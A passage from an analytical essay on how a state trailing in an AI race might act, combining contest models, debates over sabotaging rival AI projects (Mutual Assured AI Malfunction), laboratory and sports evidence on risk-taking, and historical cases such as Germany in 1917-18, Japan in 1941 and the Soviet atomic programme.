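With the penalty, moving from state 2 to state 3 is worth 8.1 to B because it delays an expected defeat by one period. Moving from state 2 to state 4 is worth 131.

Parity is worth much more when luck affects each battle, because level rivals then use up less than the whole prize fighting over it. The formulas in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, which leaves out discounting, give B's position in a contest of this length a value of 7.6 when it is one step behind, 24.5 when it is level and 52.6 when it is one step ahead. An attack that restored parity would raise the value of B's position by about 17 and lower the value of A's by about 28. So sabotage that only closes the gap helps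 the trailing state very little if the AI contest depends mostly on who has more chips, but it is worth something if the contest depends on uncertain research.

These figures leave out any retaliation by A. Once the contest is in state 4, A is one step behind and would gain 81 from a two-step attack. If A were 60 percent likely to make that attack, B's expected gain would fall from 81 to about 32.

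In a tug-of-war, only the gap between A and B matters, so B gains as much from stealing A's AI model and moving forward as from setting A back by the same distance.

### What delay alone is worth

An attack can be worthwhile even if the laggard stays behind. Suppose the leader will win in two periods and the laggard will then lose 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of that loss is 100 × 0.9² = 81. If an attack stops the leader's project for three periods, defeat comes after five periods and the present value of the loss falls to 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59. The delay is worth 22 to the laggard, even if its own project makes no progress.

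Postponing a loss of *L* from period *t* to period *t* + *d* is worth δ<sup>*t*</sup>(1 − δ<sup>*d*</sup>)*L*, where δ is the discount factor. If δ were 0.95, the same delay would be worth only 13.

A patient state can also value delay. Suppose it cares about the future as much as the present, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance in each period that the danger will pass. The leader's method might fail, the laggard might copy enough to catch up, or the two states might agree to stop. The chance that the danger remains is 81 percent after two periods and 59 percent after five, so the delay is again worth 22. If the state also discounts the future at 0.9, the delay is worth 31.

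Sabotage can give a trailing state more time, but how much of the gap it closes in that time depends on how quickly it can advance alone. In Gan's worked example, the trailing state needs a year to close a six-month gap, so an attack that delayed the leader by six months would not give it enough time to catch up.

### When an attack pays

An attack is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *R*

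where *p* is its chance of success, *G* is the gain from success, *C* is its direct cost, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *R* is the damage that retaliation would do. Suppose an attack has an even chance of achieving the delay worth 22. It costs 2 to carry out, and there is a 10 percent chance of retaliation that would cost 50. The expected gain is 11 and the expected cost is 2 + 5 = 7, so the attack pays. If retaliation would cost 200, the expected cost rises to 22 and the attack does not pay.

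This condition does not depend on how much the state spends on its own AI. In state 2 of the tug-of-war, B spends nothing on the next battle but would pay up to 81 for an attack that took it past parity. The same could be true of a laggard beyond the drop-out distance in Liu's model. To win by research, it would have to keep up with a richer rival year after year, whereas the cost of an attack depends on how well the leader protects its project.

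A trailing state may also fund the means of attack from other budgets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of arguments about sabotage and artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

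A state without an advanced AI project is also harder to deter. The leader cannot threaten to disable a project that does not exist, so it would have to threaten something else, and the dispute would spread beyond AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance before it succeeds. A state that expects such an attack then has less reason to make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first and survive.

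Hendrycks and colleagues think that this is already the default situation, because an AI project is easier to damage than to protect. Advanced training needs very large data centres. They estimate that building these underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. They describe hostile acts escalating from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and then wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

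They also think that governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. Each side should make clear what it would do at each stage, so its rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Governments should put data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They should also avoid fortifying their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable. In the condition for attacking, this keeps *p* high on both sides.

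MAIM predicts that a trailing state will turn to sabotage, or the threat of it, rather than accept defeat or stake everything on its own research. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that, without coordination, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Fear of defeat could therefore lead to either reckless research or sabotage. If the threat of sabotage works, the leader slows down without being attacked, so a lack of attacks would not show that the trailing state had given up.

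### Seeing the danger in time

To use sabotage well, the trailing state must know when the leader is close to a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this problem with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. An AI leader can advance in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the things easiest to count, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A state could miss such a breakthrough, or mistake a rival's large purchase of chips for a bid for dominance when the rival was only building an ordinary cloud service.

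Errors of the second kind could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is in the final stage. A warning sign appears 80 percent of the time if the rival is in that stage and 10 percent if it is not. After seeing the sign, the government should put the chance at only about 30 percent. In the earlier example, the expected gain from attacking then falls from 11 to 3.3, which is less than the expected loss of 7.

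The government may attack anyway if it thinks missing a real threat would be fatal. The AI Frontiers commentary describes a possible spiral in which each side suspects that the other is about to attack out of fear, and so has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the point at which large numbers of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers is a usable warning line. They say most forecasts put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks the gap could be only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could support an earlier line with more margin for error, and that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, the United States has hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack without saying exactly how severe, and no rival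 has shut down the U.S. power grid.

Secrecy inside AI companies makes sabotage harder to time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree to slow their research but can observe a rival's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. A state relying on sabotage would also learn of its rival's progress late. Suppose B believes the tug-of-war is in state 2 when hidden progress has already taken A to state 1. A two-step attack that B expected to be worth 81 would only restore parity, which is worth 0.

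### Whether the delay would be long enough

Even a well-timed attack may not delay the leader for long. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere, and that research ideas would survive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

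Defenders of MAIM think an attacker would not have to hit every site. The most advanced training still takes place in a few large facilities with expensive, hard-to-replace hardware. Delaney adds that even a successful defence would use up the leader's time and money, which might let the laggard catch up. If the leader suspected that someone had tampered with its systems, it might also hesitate to use them for military purposes.

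These answers depend on AI development staying concentrated and visible. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while states can see and damage each other's projects. States can probably do both today, because advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that may not last. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the most capable systems but weak enough for a rival government to get in, and such a level may not exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other lesser sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

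The threat of a long delay may also fail to deter the leader. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argued in an earlier essay that a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as it would if a rival destroyed the project. Suppose the leader needs to spend another 10 to finish, and finishing is worth 100. If rivals disable the project 80 percent of the time, continuing is still worth an average of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the leader continues. If the attack also did damage worth 50 outside the project, continuing would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −30, and the leader would stop. Deterring a determined leader therefore seems to require threatening more than its AI project, which makes escalation more likely.

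Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even if the leader continued, because it could steer the leader away from the most dangerous methods, and protecting the project would leave less money for research. In the example, if protection cost a further 15 and the rivals' success rate stayed the same, continuing would be worth −5. But the leader would buy protection only if it expected this to reduce that rate, so the threat may slow the leader without stopping it.

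### Whether an attack would lead to war

Retaliation might well hurt the trailing state more than the delay would help it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Suppose that nuclear war would lower the laggard's payoff by 10,000. An attack lowers it by 2, has an even chance of success, and would delay defeat from two periods away to five. The table shows the highest chance of nuclear war the laggard would accept.

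| Cost of losing the AI contest | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 11% |

A state that saw defeat as equally bad as nuclear war would accept an 11 percent chance of war for a temporary delay, while one that saw defeat as a hundredth as bad would accept almost no risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that foreign governments would accept the risk of nuclear escalation to avoid a threat to their sovereignty. How strongly a government holds this view therefore matters more here than the technical details of the attack.

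Some forms of sabotage would carry much less risk than others. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between rivals are already routine, while strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would be far outside current norms. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war. But AI facilities support a country's economy and armed forces, so the leader might take an attack on them more seriously than the laggard intended.

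Mazarr thinks MAIM would increase the danger by committing both sides to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the development of superintelligence, which would tempt frightened states to attack with or without MAIM, and that agreed stages and inspections would make a mistake less likely. This is a reasonable defence of the rules, but it does not show that the laggard would attack.

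Mazarr also doubts that there will be a single moment at which a state must attack or lose. He expects AI to improve at different speeds in different fields and to take years to bring practical advantages. He adds that, according to most reports on official Chinese views, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Under those conditions, the expected gain from an attack is small.

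He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they hide, disperse and strengthen their own. The promise would reduce the laggard's fear, and the protection would make an attack less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection to cause panic instead, because a hidden and heavily defended project would look like preparation for dominance. Who is right probably depends on whether the laggard believes it can stay close behind, since a state that expects to keep up can more easily tolerate a rival's fortified data centre.

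### Whether the leader would believe the threat

A trailing state can gain from threatening sabotage without carrying it out, but only if the leader takes the threat seriously. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American officials might wrongly dismiss a serious one. The leader might also threaten severe retaliation, hoping the trailing state will back down first.

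The laggard could make its threat more believable by starting with minor acts, because each one would show that it was willing to accept some risk. It could also offer to limit its own AI programme. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to compromise if both sides slowed down. A trailing state that feared superintelligence might accept such limits, but one that only wanted to win would not.

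Delaney breaks the MAIM prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence.

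The same estimates imply about a 42 percent chance that China would attack effectively, and about a 17 percent chance that it would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and he points out that the steps affect each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response. But the estimates suggest that the trailing state could be more likely to attack than to get the slowdown it wanted.

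## What experiments and tournaments show

Researchers cannot stage an AI race between two states, so the evidence comes from small contests that economists have paid volunteers to play and from records of what athletes attempt when they fall behind. The experiments mostly measure effort, and the sports studies mostly measure risk.

### Whether players who fall behind stop spending

In Konrad and Kovenock's tug-of-war model, two equal players bid heavily in the first battle, and the loser then gives up. *The Tug-of-War in the Laboratory* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2018) tested this prediction experimentally. Subjects often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones.

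These two departures from the theory may have the same cause. In the earlier example, winning the first battle was worth 72.9 to each player only because the loser then stopped resisting. A player who expects a rival to fight on has less to gain from an early win, and so has reason to bid less for it. The subjects may have expected each other to persist, or they may just have started cautiously.

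Subjects also tended to bid more the longer a contest lasted, although in a Markov perfect equilibrium effort depends only on the current position. Real players may feel committed by what they have already spent, even though they cannot get it back.

Deck and Sheremeta also compared three changes that should reduce bids equally. In the earlier example, the highest bid falls from 72.9 to 65.6 if the prize falls from 100 to 90, if each side needs four wins in a row instead of three, or if the discount factor falls from 0.9 to about 0.87. In the experiment, requiring the extra win reduced bids more than lowering the prize or the discount factor did. If governments react the same way, a trailing state's spending may depend more on how far away the end of the race seems than on how much it would gain by winning.

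Gelder and Kovenock had subjects play a series of battles, either with or without a penalty for the loser. Theory predicts that a trailing player will make a last stand if there is a penalty and surrender if there is none. The pooled results gave these predictions mixed support. The evidence was clearer for individuals, most of whom fitted one of a few types. The most common behaviour was escalation, in which a player raises its effort as the contest goes on, which they had not expected from the theory.

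The penalty affected how often subjects surrendered, but many kept spending when, in theory, they should have stopped. A trailing state that behaved like them would be slower to give up than the discouragement argument suggests, even if defeat would do it little harm.

Zizzo (2002) ran an experiment to test the model in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty*, which predicts that the leader will make more effort than the follower and that both will make more as the gap narrows. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers, except perhaps followers who were a long way behind, and leaders who were far ahead did not invest as if they had no rival. Players who were level did invest more near the end, as the model predicts, but players generally invested more the further they had advanced, so being level may not have been the reason.

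A more recent experiment supports the discouragement argument better. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired subjects at random in a race with no fixed end date and gave some a head start. Average effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers, and players who started behind were less likely to win. The two experiments' results may conflict less than they seem to, because Zizzo's comparison left out followers who were far behind. Kassab and Xie's average covers all followers, so a few who had nearly given up could pull it down.

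Kassab and Xie also let players benefit from each other's research. Players invested more after a round in which they had gained from these spillovers, which suggests that a trailing state might be willing to spend more if it could copy the leader.

Some evidence on effort comes from outside the laboratory. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) cites a 2011 study by Brown, which found that competitors perform worse when they face a superstar who is very likely to win. It also cites large studies of basketball, football and rugby that reject the idea that being slightly behind makes a team more likely to win. Any extra effort that a small deficit inspires does not seem to outweigh the deficit.

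### Whether players who fall behind take bigger risks

Weightlifting makes risk unusually easy to measure, because lifters publicly announce the weight they will attempt. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete makes three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. A heavier lift adds more to the score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail, so Genakos and Pagliero treat a heavier announcement as a riskier choice.

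Better lifters choose heavier weights and also rank higher, so simply comparing athletes would be misleading. Genakos and Pagliero therefore compared each athlete's choices at different points in the same competition. The table shows how much more weight an athlete announced at various ranks than when in first place.

| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
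| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 8th | 0.81 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Athletes take the most risk in sixth place. Those ranked lower take less, and below seventeenth place they take about as much as the leader. These figures may understate the effect, because an athlete's luck on one attempt affects both their rank and their next announcement. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this, athletes announced at least 1.8 kg more in sixth place than when leading, which is half the usual increase between attempts. With this correction, risk returned to the leader's level between eleventh and fifteenth place.

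The biggest differences between neighbouring ranks are between first and second and between third and fourth. The leader gains nothing from a change in the ranking, while the athlete in second place might win gold. An athlete in fourth has much more to gain from moving up one place than to lose from moving down one, because third place brings a medal and fourth does not.

The distance to nearby rivals also matters. Compared with athletes who had close rivals both above and below, those with only a close rival above announced 1.2 kg more, and those with only a close rival below announced 1.2 kg less. A state trailing in AI may likewise take fewer risks if a third state is close behind it, although a sporting ranking gives competitors a reason to protect their place that an AI race with only one prize would not.

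Weightlifting supports a version of Liu's argument in which a laggard takes more risk when it is a little behind than when it is far behind. However, Liu's laggard uses the risky method however far behind it is, until it quits. The lifters' risk-taking declined gradually as they fell further behind, and the data do not show whether they were also trying less hard. The extra risk was also small. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about one percentage point, so the extra 1.8 kg in sixth place lowered it by about two points.

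An athlete attempting a given weight was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, probably because of the pressure of leading. If something similar happens in other contests, laggards have a slightly better chance of catching up than in the models, where being ahead does not make a player worse at competing.

Nishihata and Otani's own study covers more than 250,000 entrants in bench-press competitions. Athletes attempted heavier weights both when their rank was threatened and when they had a chance to overtake a rival. In weightlifting, both situations also change the weight attempted, but they don't both increase it. Bench-pressers trying to pass a higher-ranked rival succeeded less often, especially on their third and last attempt, while those facing a rival below them were slightly more likely to succeed.

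The two studies disagree about athletes with a position to defend. Genakos and Pagliero found that a close rival below and a distant one above made athletes more cautious, while Nishihata and Otani found that pressure from below made them bolder. Bench-press competitions are amateur and have no prize money, so their competitors may care less about protecting their rank than Olympic athletes with sponsors do. In Liu's model, a gamble by the leading state might mean that it expects its rival to quit, but if leaders also take more risks under pressure, a gamble would not necessarily mean that.

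Evidence from mutual funds is closer to the argument about rulers who gamble when other people bear the losses, because a fund manager chooses the risk while the investors bear most of the loss. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies from the 1990s which found that funds with poor midyear results made their investments more volatile.

Not every study finds this pattern. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a tournament where one side started with an advantage. It found no support for three theoretical predictions: that the leading team will try harder after its early success, that it may sabotage its opponent to protect its lead, and that the trailing team will take more risks in the final stage. This null result does not outweigh the weightlifting data, but it suggests that laggards do not always take more risks.

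### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

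Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all of its points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

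Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players' risk attitudes, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, even though two players who always chose Unsafe under the higher risk could expect only about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. The researchers later added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

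The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, in which the rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. Suppose a player who chose Safe in the last round has a 58 percent chance of choosing Unsafe now, the average for the whole experiment. By one of the paper's two fullest estimates, that chance would rise to about 72 percent if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the last round.

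Position had a weaker effect than the rival's last move. If both players had chosen Safe in the last round, the same estimate puts the chance of Unsafe at about 65 percent for a player one step behind and 51 percent for a player one step ahead. A deficit of about two steps would match the effect of the rival's last move, and falling that far behind takes at least four rounds. The effect of position was statistically significant by the usual standard when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not when it left that out (p = 0.113).

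The effect of position also depended on the players' last moves. The table gives the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step that a player is ahead, calculated from the two sets of estimates.

| Last round | Leaving out the first move | Including the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −21% | −26% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −4% | −8% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +23% | +19% |
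| Both chose Unsafe | +28% | +23% |

Being ahead made a player more cautious only if it had just played Safe. A player that had just played Unsafe was, if anything, more likely to do so again when it was ahead. In a simpler analysis that estimated a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this result was not significant by the usual standard either. This may be partly because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many players who tend to choose Unsafe.

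The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is also somewhat uncertain. In another regression in the paper, which allows each pair its own underlying rate of Unsafe play, the effects of the rival's move and of position are about the same size, and both narrowly miss significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). The apparent effect of the rival's move may partly reflect pairs in which both people were willing to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their results show associations rather than causal effects, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

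The rules gave laggards a strong reason to choose Unsafe. A player who was sure to lose would earn an extra 1.4 points per round by choosing it and could not suffer a setback. That player's losses were capped, as in the theory of gambling for resurrection. For a player who was sure to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, each additional Unsafe choice would add nearly 7 percentage points to the chance of losing everything, an average loss far larger than the 1.4 points gained. Given these different incentives, position had surprisingly little effect.

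An Unsafe move always added 1.5 steps, so it resembles skipping safety work more than betting on an untried design. Players could not spend less or drop out, so the experiment does not test whether those who fall behind give up.

### Small prizes, single players and no sabotage

The prize in the AI race experiment was worth £2, and a player who lost everything still kept a £2 payment for taking part. People may take risks with such small sums that they would not take with a country's security. Weightlifters have much more at stake, since a medal can bring sponsorship, cash or a government job. Genakos and Pagliero found that athletes, especially those near the bottom of the ranking, announced heavier weights at the Olympics and World Championships than at the European Championships. That agrees with Liu's prediction that a larger prize makes competitors who are far behind keep gambling for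 longer. But an athlete who fails an Olympic lift can usually compete again, while a state defeated by a rival with a decisive advantage might not get another chance.

None of the experiments let the trailing player choose between attacking the leader and accepting defeat. Nishihata and Otani note that sabotage is less likely in sport than in workplaces, and the study of two-stage tournaments looked for it only among leaders. The evidence therefore shows how laggards behave when they can change only their own progress, and leaves open whether a trailing state that had given up on research would turn to sabotage. Players in the AI race experiment also could not negotiate a slowdown, although their responses to each other's moves suggest that a believable promise to play Safe might have helped.

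The players were also mostly individuals who bore the consequences of their own choices, unlike the rulers in Downs and Rocke's theory. Only the mutual-fund studies separate the person who decides from the people who bear the consequences. In weightlifting the coach usually chooses the weight, but coach and athlete both want the lift to succeed, whereas a ruler and a country may want different things from a war.

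Finally, athletes know the odds much better than governments would. A lifter knows from years of training how often a given weight is likely to succeed, and a board shows everyone's attempts and results. A government choosing an untried AI design has no comparable record of past attempts and may not know how far behind it is. Weightlifters take less risk when they can see that the leaders are out of reach. A state without that information might keep gambling from a hopeless position, or give up while it still had a chance.

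## How states have behaved when defeat or a rival's breakthrough was near

Rulers who are losing a war face the same kind of choice as trailing competitors in games and weightlifting contests, but a wrong decision can lose them their country or their lives. Political scientists have tested the gambling argument on these rulers' decisions about whether to end a war that is going badly and whether to start a new conflict. The argument is much better at explaining why losing wars drag on than why conflicts begin.

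### Ending a losing war

Goemans argues that rulers of mixed regimes have little reason to settle a losing war, because even a moderate defeat is likely to bring them exile, prison or death. Consistent with this, wars in which a mixed regime is losing last longer than other wars and kill more soldiers on both sides.

A long war shows that the losing side refused to settle, but not that it took bigger risks. An army can refuse to surrender and still fight cautiously, and a weak government may fight on because its factions cannot agree on terms.

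In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok tested something closer to risk, using a random sample of civil wars worldwide between 1980 and 2010. Prorok recorded which government and rebel leaders were "culpable", or responsible for their side's part in the war. Culpable leaders made fewer concessions, and their wars were less likely to end and more likely to have an extreme outcome. Gambling should produce a wider spread of outcomes like this. Culpable leaders were also more likely to be punished for fighting badly, so they had the motive that the theory requires.

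Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, argues that leaders whom the public can credibly link to the decision to go to war are much more likely to be punished at home for failing to win than leaders who had no part in it. Croco offers this as an alternative to explanations based on regime type, since the same democracy could persist in a hopeless war under the president who started it and withdraw under a successor. But leaders who chose a war may also believe in it more than their successors do, so some of their persistence may come from conviction rather than fear of punishment.

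### Starting a conflict

If rulers generally gambled when their position was in danger, those about to lose office should start more conflicts. Chiozza and Goemans tested this in *Peace through Insecurity* with data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. For each leader in each year, they recorded any loss of office and any international crisis the leader started by threatening or using force. The United States therefore has two entries for 1953, and that year's crisis with Guatemala counts as Eisenhower's, not Truman's.

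A leader's risk of losing office may affect the decision to start a crisis, and a crisis may affect that risk. Chiozza and Goemans therefore first estimated each leader's risk of losing office from facts such as economic growth, the leader's age and how long leaders in that country usually last. They then checked whether leaders with a higher estimated risk started more crises, allowing for other influences such as the type of regime and the number of bordering countries.

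Those leaders started fewer crises. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader starts a crisis in a given year.

| Regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democratic | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| In turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Insecure leaders seem to have passed up a gamble on conflict that carried little political risk. A democratic leader at peace had about a 17 percent chance of losing office in a given year. The chance fell to about 9 percent after a victory and was about 15 percent after a defeat, which is not significantly different from peacetime. So victory helped leaders stay in office, as the gambling argument requires, and defeat did them little harm. However, leaders whose circumstances made a crisis likely were more likely to lose office, so coming close to a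 crisis may itself have put them at risk.

The method depends on some assumptions that the data cannot confirm. For example, it assumes that a leader's age affects the decision to start a crisis only through the risk of losing office. Chiozza and Goemans tested one assumption of this kind by allowing the result of one conflict to affect the decision to start the next. The estimated effect of insecurity fell by half but remained statistically significant.

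These data also cannot show what rulers do once a war is going badly. Chiozza and Goemans counted only new crises, so a desperate offensive in the middle of a war does not count as a gamble. They also did not distinguish a leader who lost an election and retired comfortably from one who was overthrown in a coup and imprisoned.

Insecurity alone therefore does not seem to make rulers reckless, although responsibility for a failing war may. A state trailing in AI would normally be at peace, so its ruler would resemble the insecure leaders in these data more than a ruler losing a war, unless the rival's victory looked both certain and ruinous.

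### Germany in 1917 and 1918

By the end of 1916, Germany's commanders expected to lose a long war. The Allies had more men and more industry, and the British blockade had left German cities short of food. Germany proposed peace talks in December without stating its terms, and the Allies refused.

Later that month Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, argued that submarines should sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. He calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The campaign would probably bring the United States into the war, but he expected Britain to give in before American troops could make a difference. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted the plan because it risked war with the United States, but he gave way in January 1917.

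The submarines sank more than 600,000 tons of shipping a month on average from February to June, about what Holtzendorff had promised. But Britain organised its merchant ships into convoys, grew more food and kept fighting, and the United States declared war in April.

A year later Germany gambled again. Peace with Russia had freed dozens of divisions for the Western Front, where Germany briefly had more troops than the Allies, but American soldiers were arriving in growing numbers. Erich Ludendorff, who directed German strategy, attacked in March 1918. When Prince Max of Baden asked him what would happen if the offensive failed, Ludendorff said Germany would have to perish. The army advanced up to 40 miles but lost hundreds of thousands of men it could not replace, and Germany asked for an armistice in October.

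Germany could have stayed on the defensive and offered to give up Belgium. Imperial Germany kept most of its people out of power without fully suppressing opposition, so it fits Goemans's description of a regime whose rulers fear even a moderate defeat. Their fear was reasonable, since a revolution in November 1918 sent the Kaiser into exile. But Ludendorff may also have thought he would win. An overconfident commander can order the same attack as one who knowingly takes a bad bet, and a commander's later account is weak evidence of which he was.

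### Japan in 1941

In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern French Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets and soon cut off oil sales. Japan had bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most. Its navy was about 70 percent as large as the American navy, but its planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30 percent by 1944 as the United States completed new ships. Japan could not hope to keep up, because the United States made more than ten times as much steel.

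In August 1941 a Japanese government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. In September Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a sick man who would certainly decline without an operation and might be saved by a dangerous one. Japan planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fortify the western Pacific, hoping that the United States would tire of fighting and negotiate.

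Japan could probably have ended the embargo by withdrawing from China. That would have left the home islands untouched, but Japan's leaders thought it would reduce the country to a minor power. They also had reason to fear their own army, whose officers had murdered several senior officials in a failed coup in 1936. A cabinet that ordered a retreat might not have survived.

Germany in 1918 and Japan in 1941 both attacked when their position was temporarily good and about to get worse. A laggard in Liu's model also gambles while the gap is still small enough to close, but the gap in the model does not widen on a known schedule.

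### The Soviet Union under the American monopoly

The Soviet Union's position in August 1945 was in some ways closer to that of a state trailing in AI. The United States had just shown the power of the atomic bomb, which no other country had. The Soviet Union had good reason to give up trying to catch up, because it had also lost about 27 million people in the war, and a famine followed in 1946.

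Stalin did the opposite. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he set up a committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, to build a bomb almost regardless of cost. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied an American design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied.

Contest theory can explain this if the first bomb did not decide the contest. The United States had at most a few dozen bombs as late as 1947, and the Soviet army could have threatened western Europe in reply. A bomb's main use was to deter attack, so it was worth nearly as much to the second state that built one as to the first, and the Soviet Union could gain most of the prize without overtaking the United States. Spying also reduced the work needed to catch up.

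The Soviet Union did not attack the American project either. It had no bomber that could reach the American plants and return, and a strike would have given the United States a reason to use its bombs. It also rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which would have required it to accept inspection and stop its own work before the United States gave up its weapons. A trailing state has little reason to accept terms that preserve its rival's lead.

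The Soviet Union did not yet have nuclear weapons when it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and it kept the blockade up for nearly a year. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019), a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, shows that such challenges are common. From 1945 to 2010 there were 16 wars between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one, compared with 19 between states without nuclear weapons.

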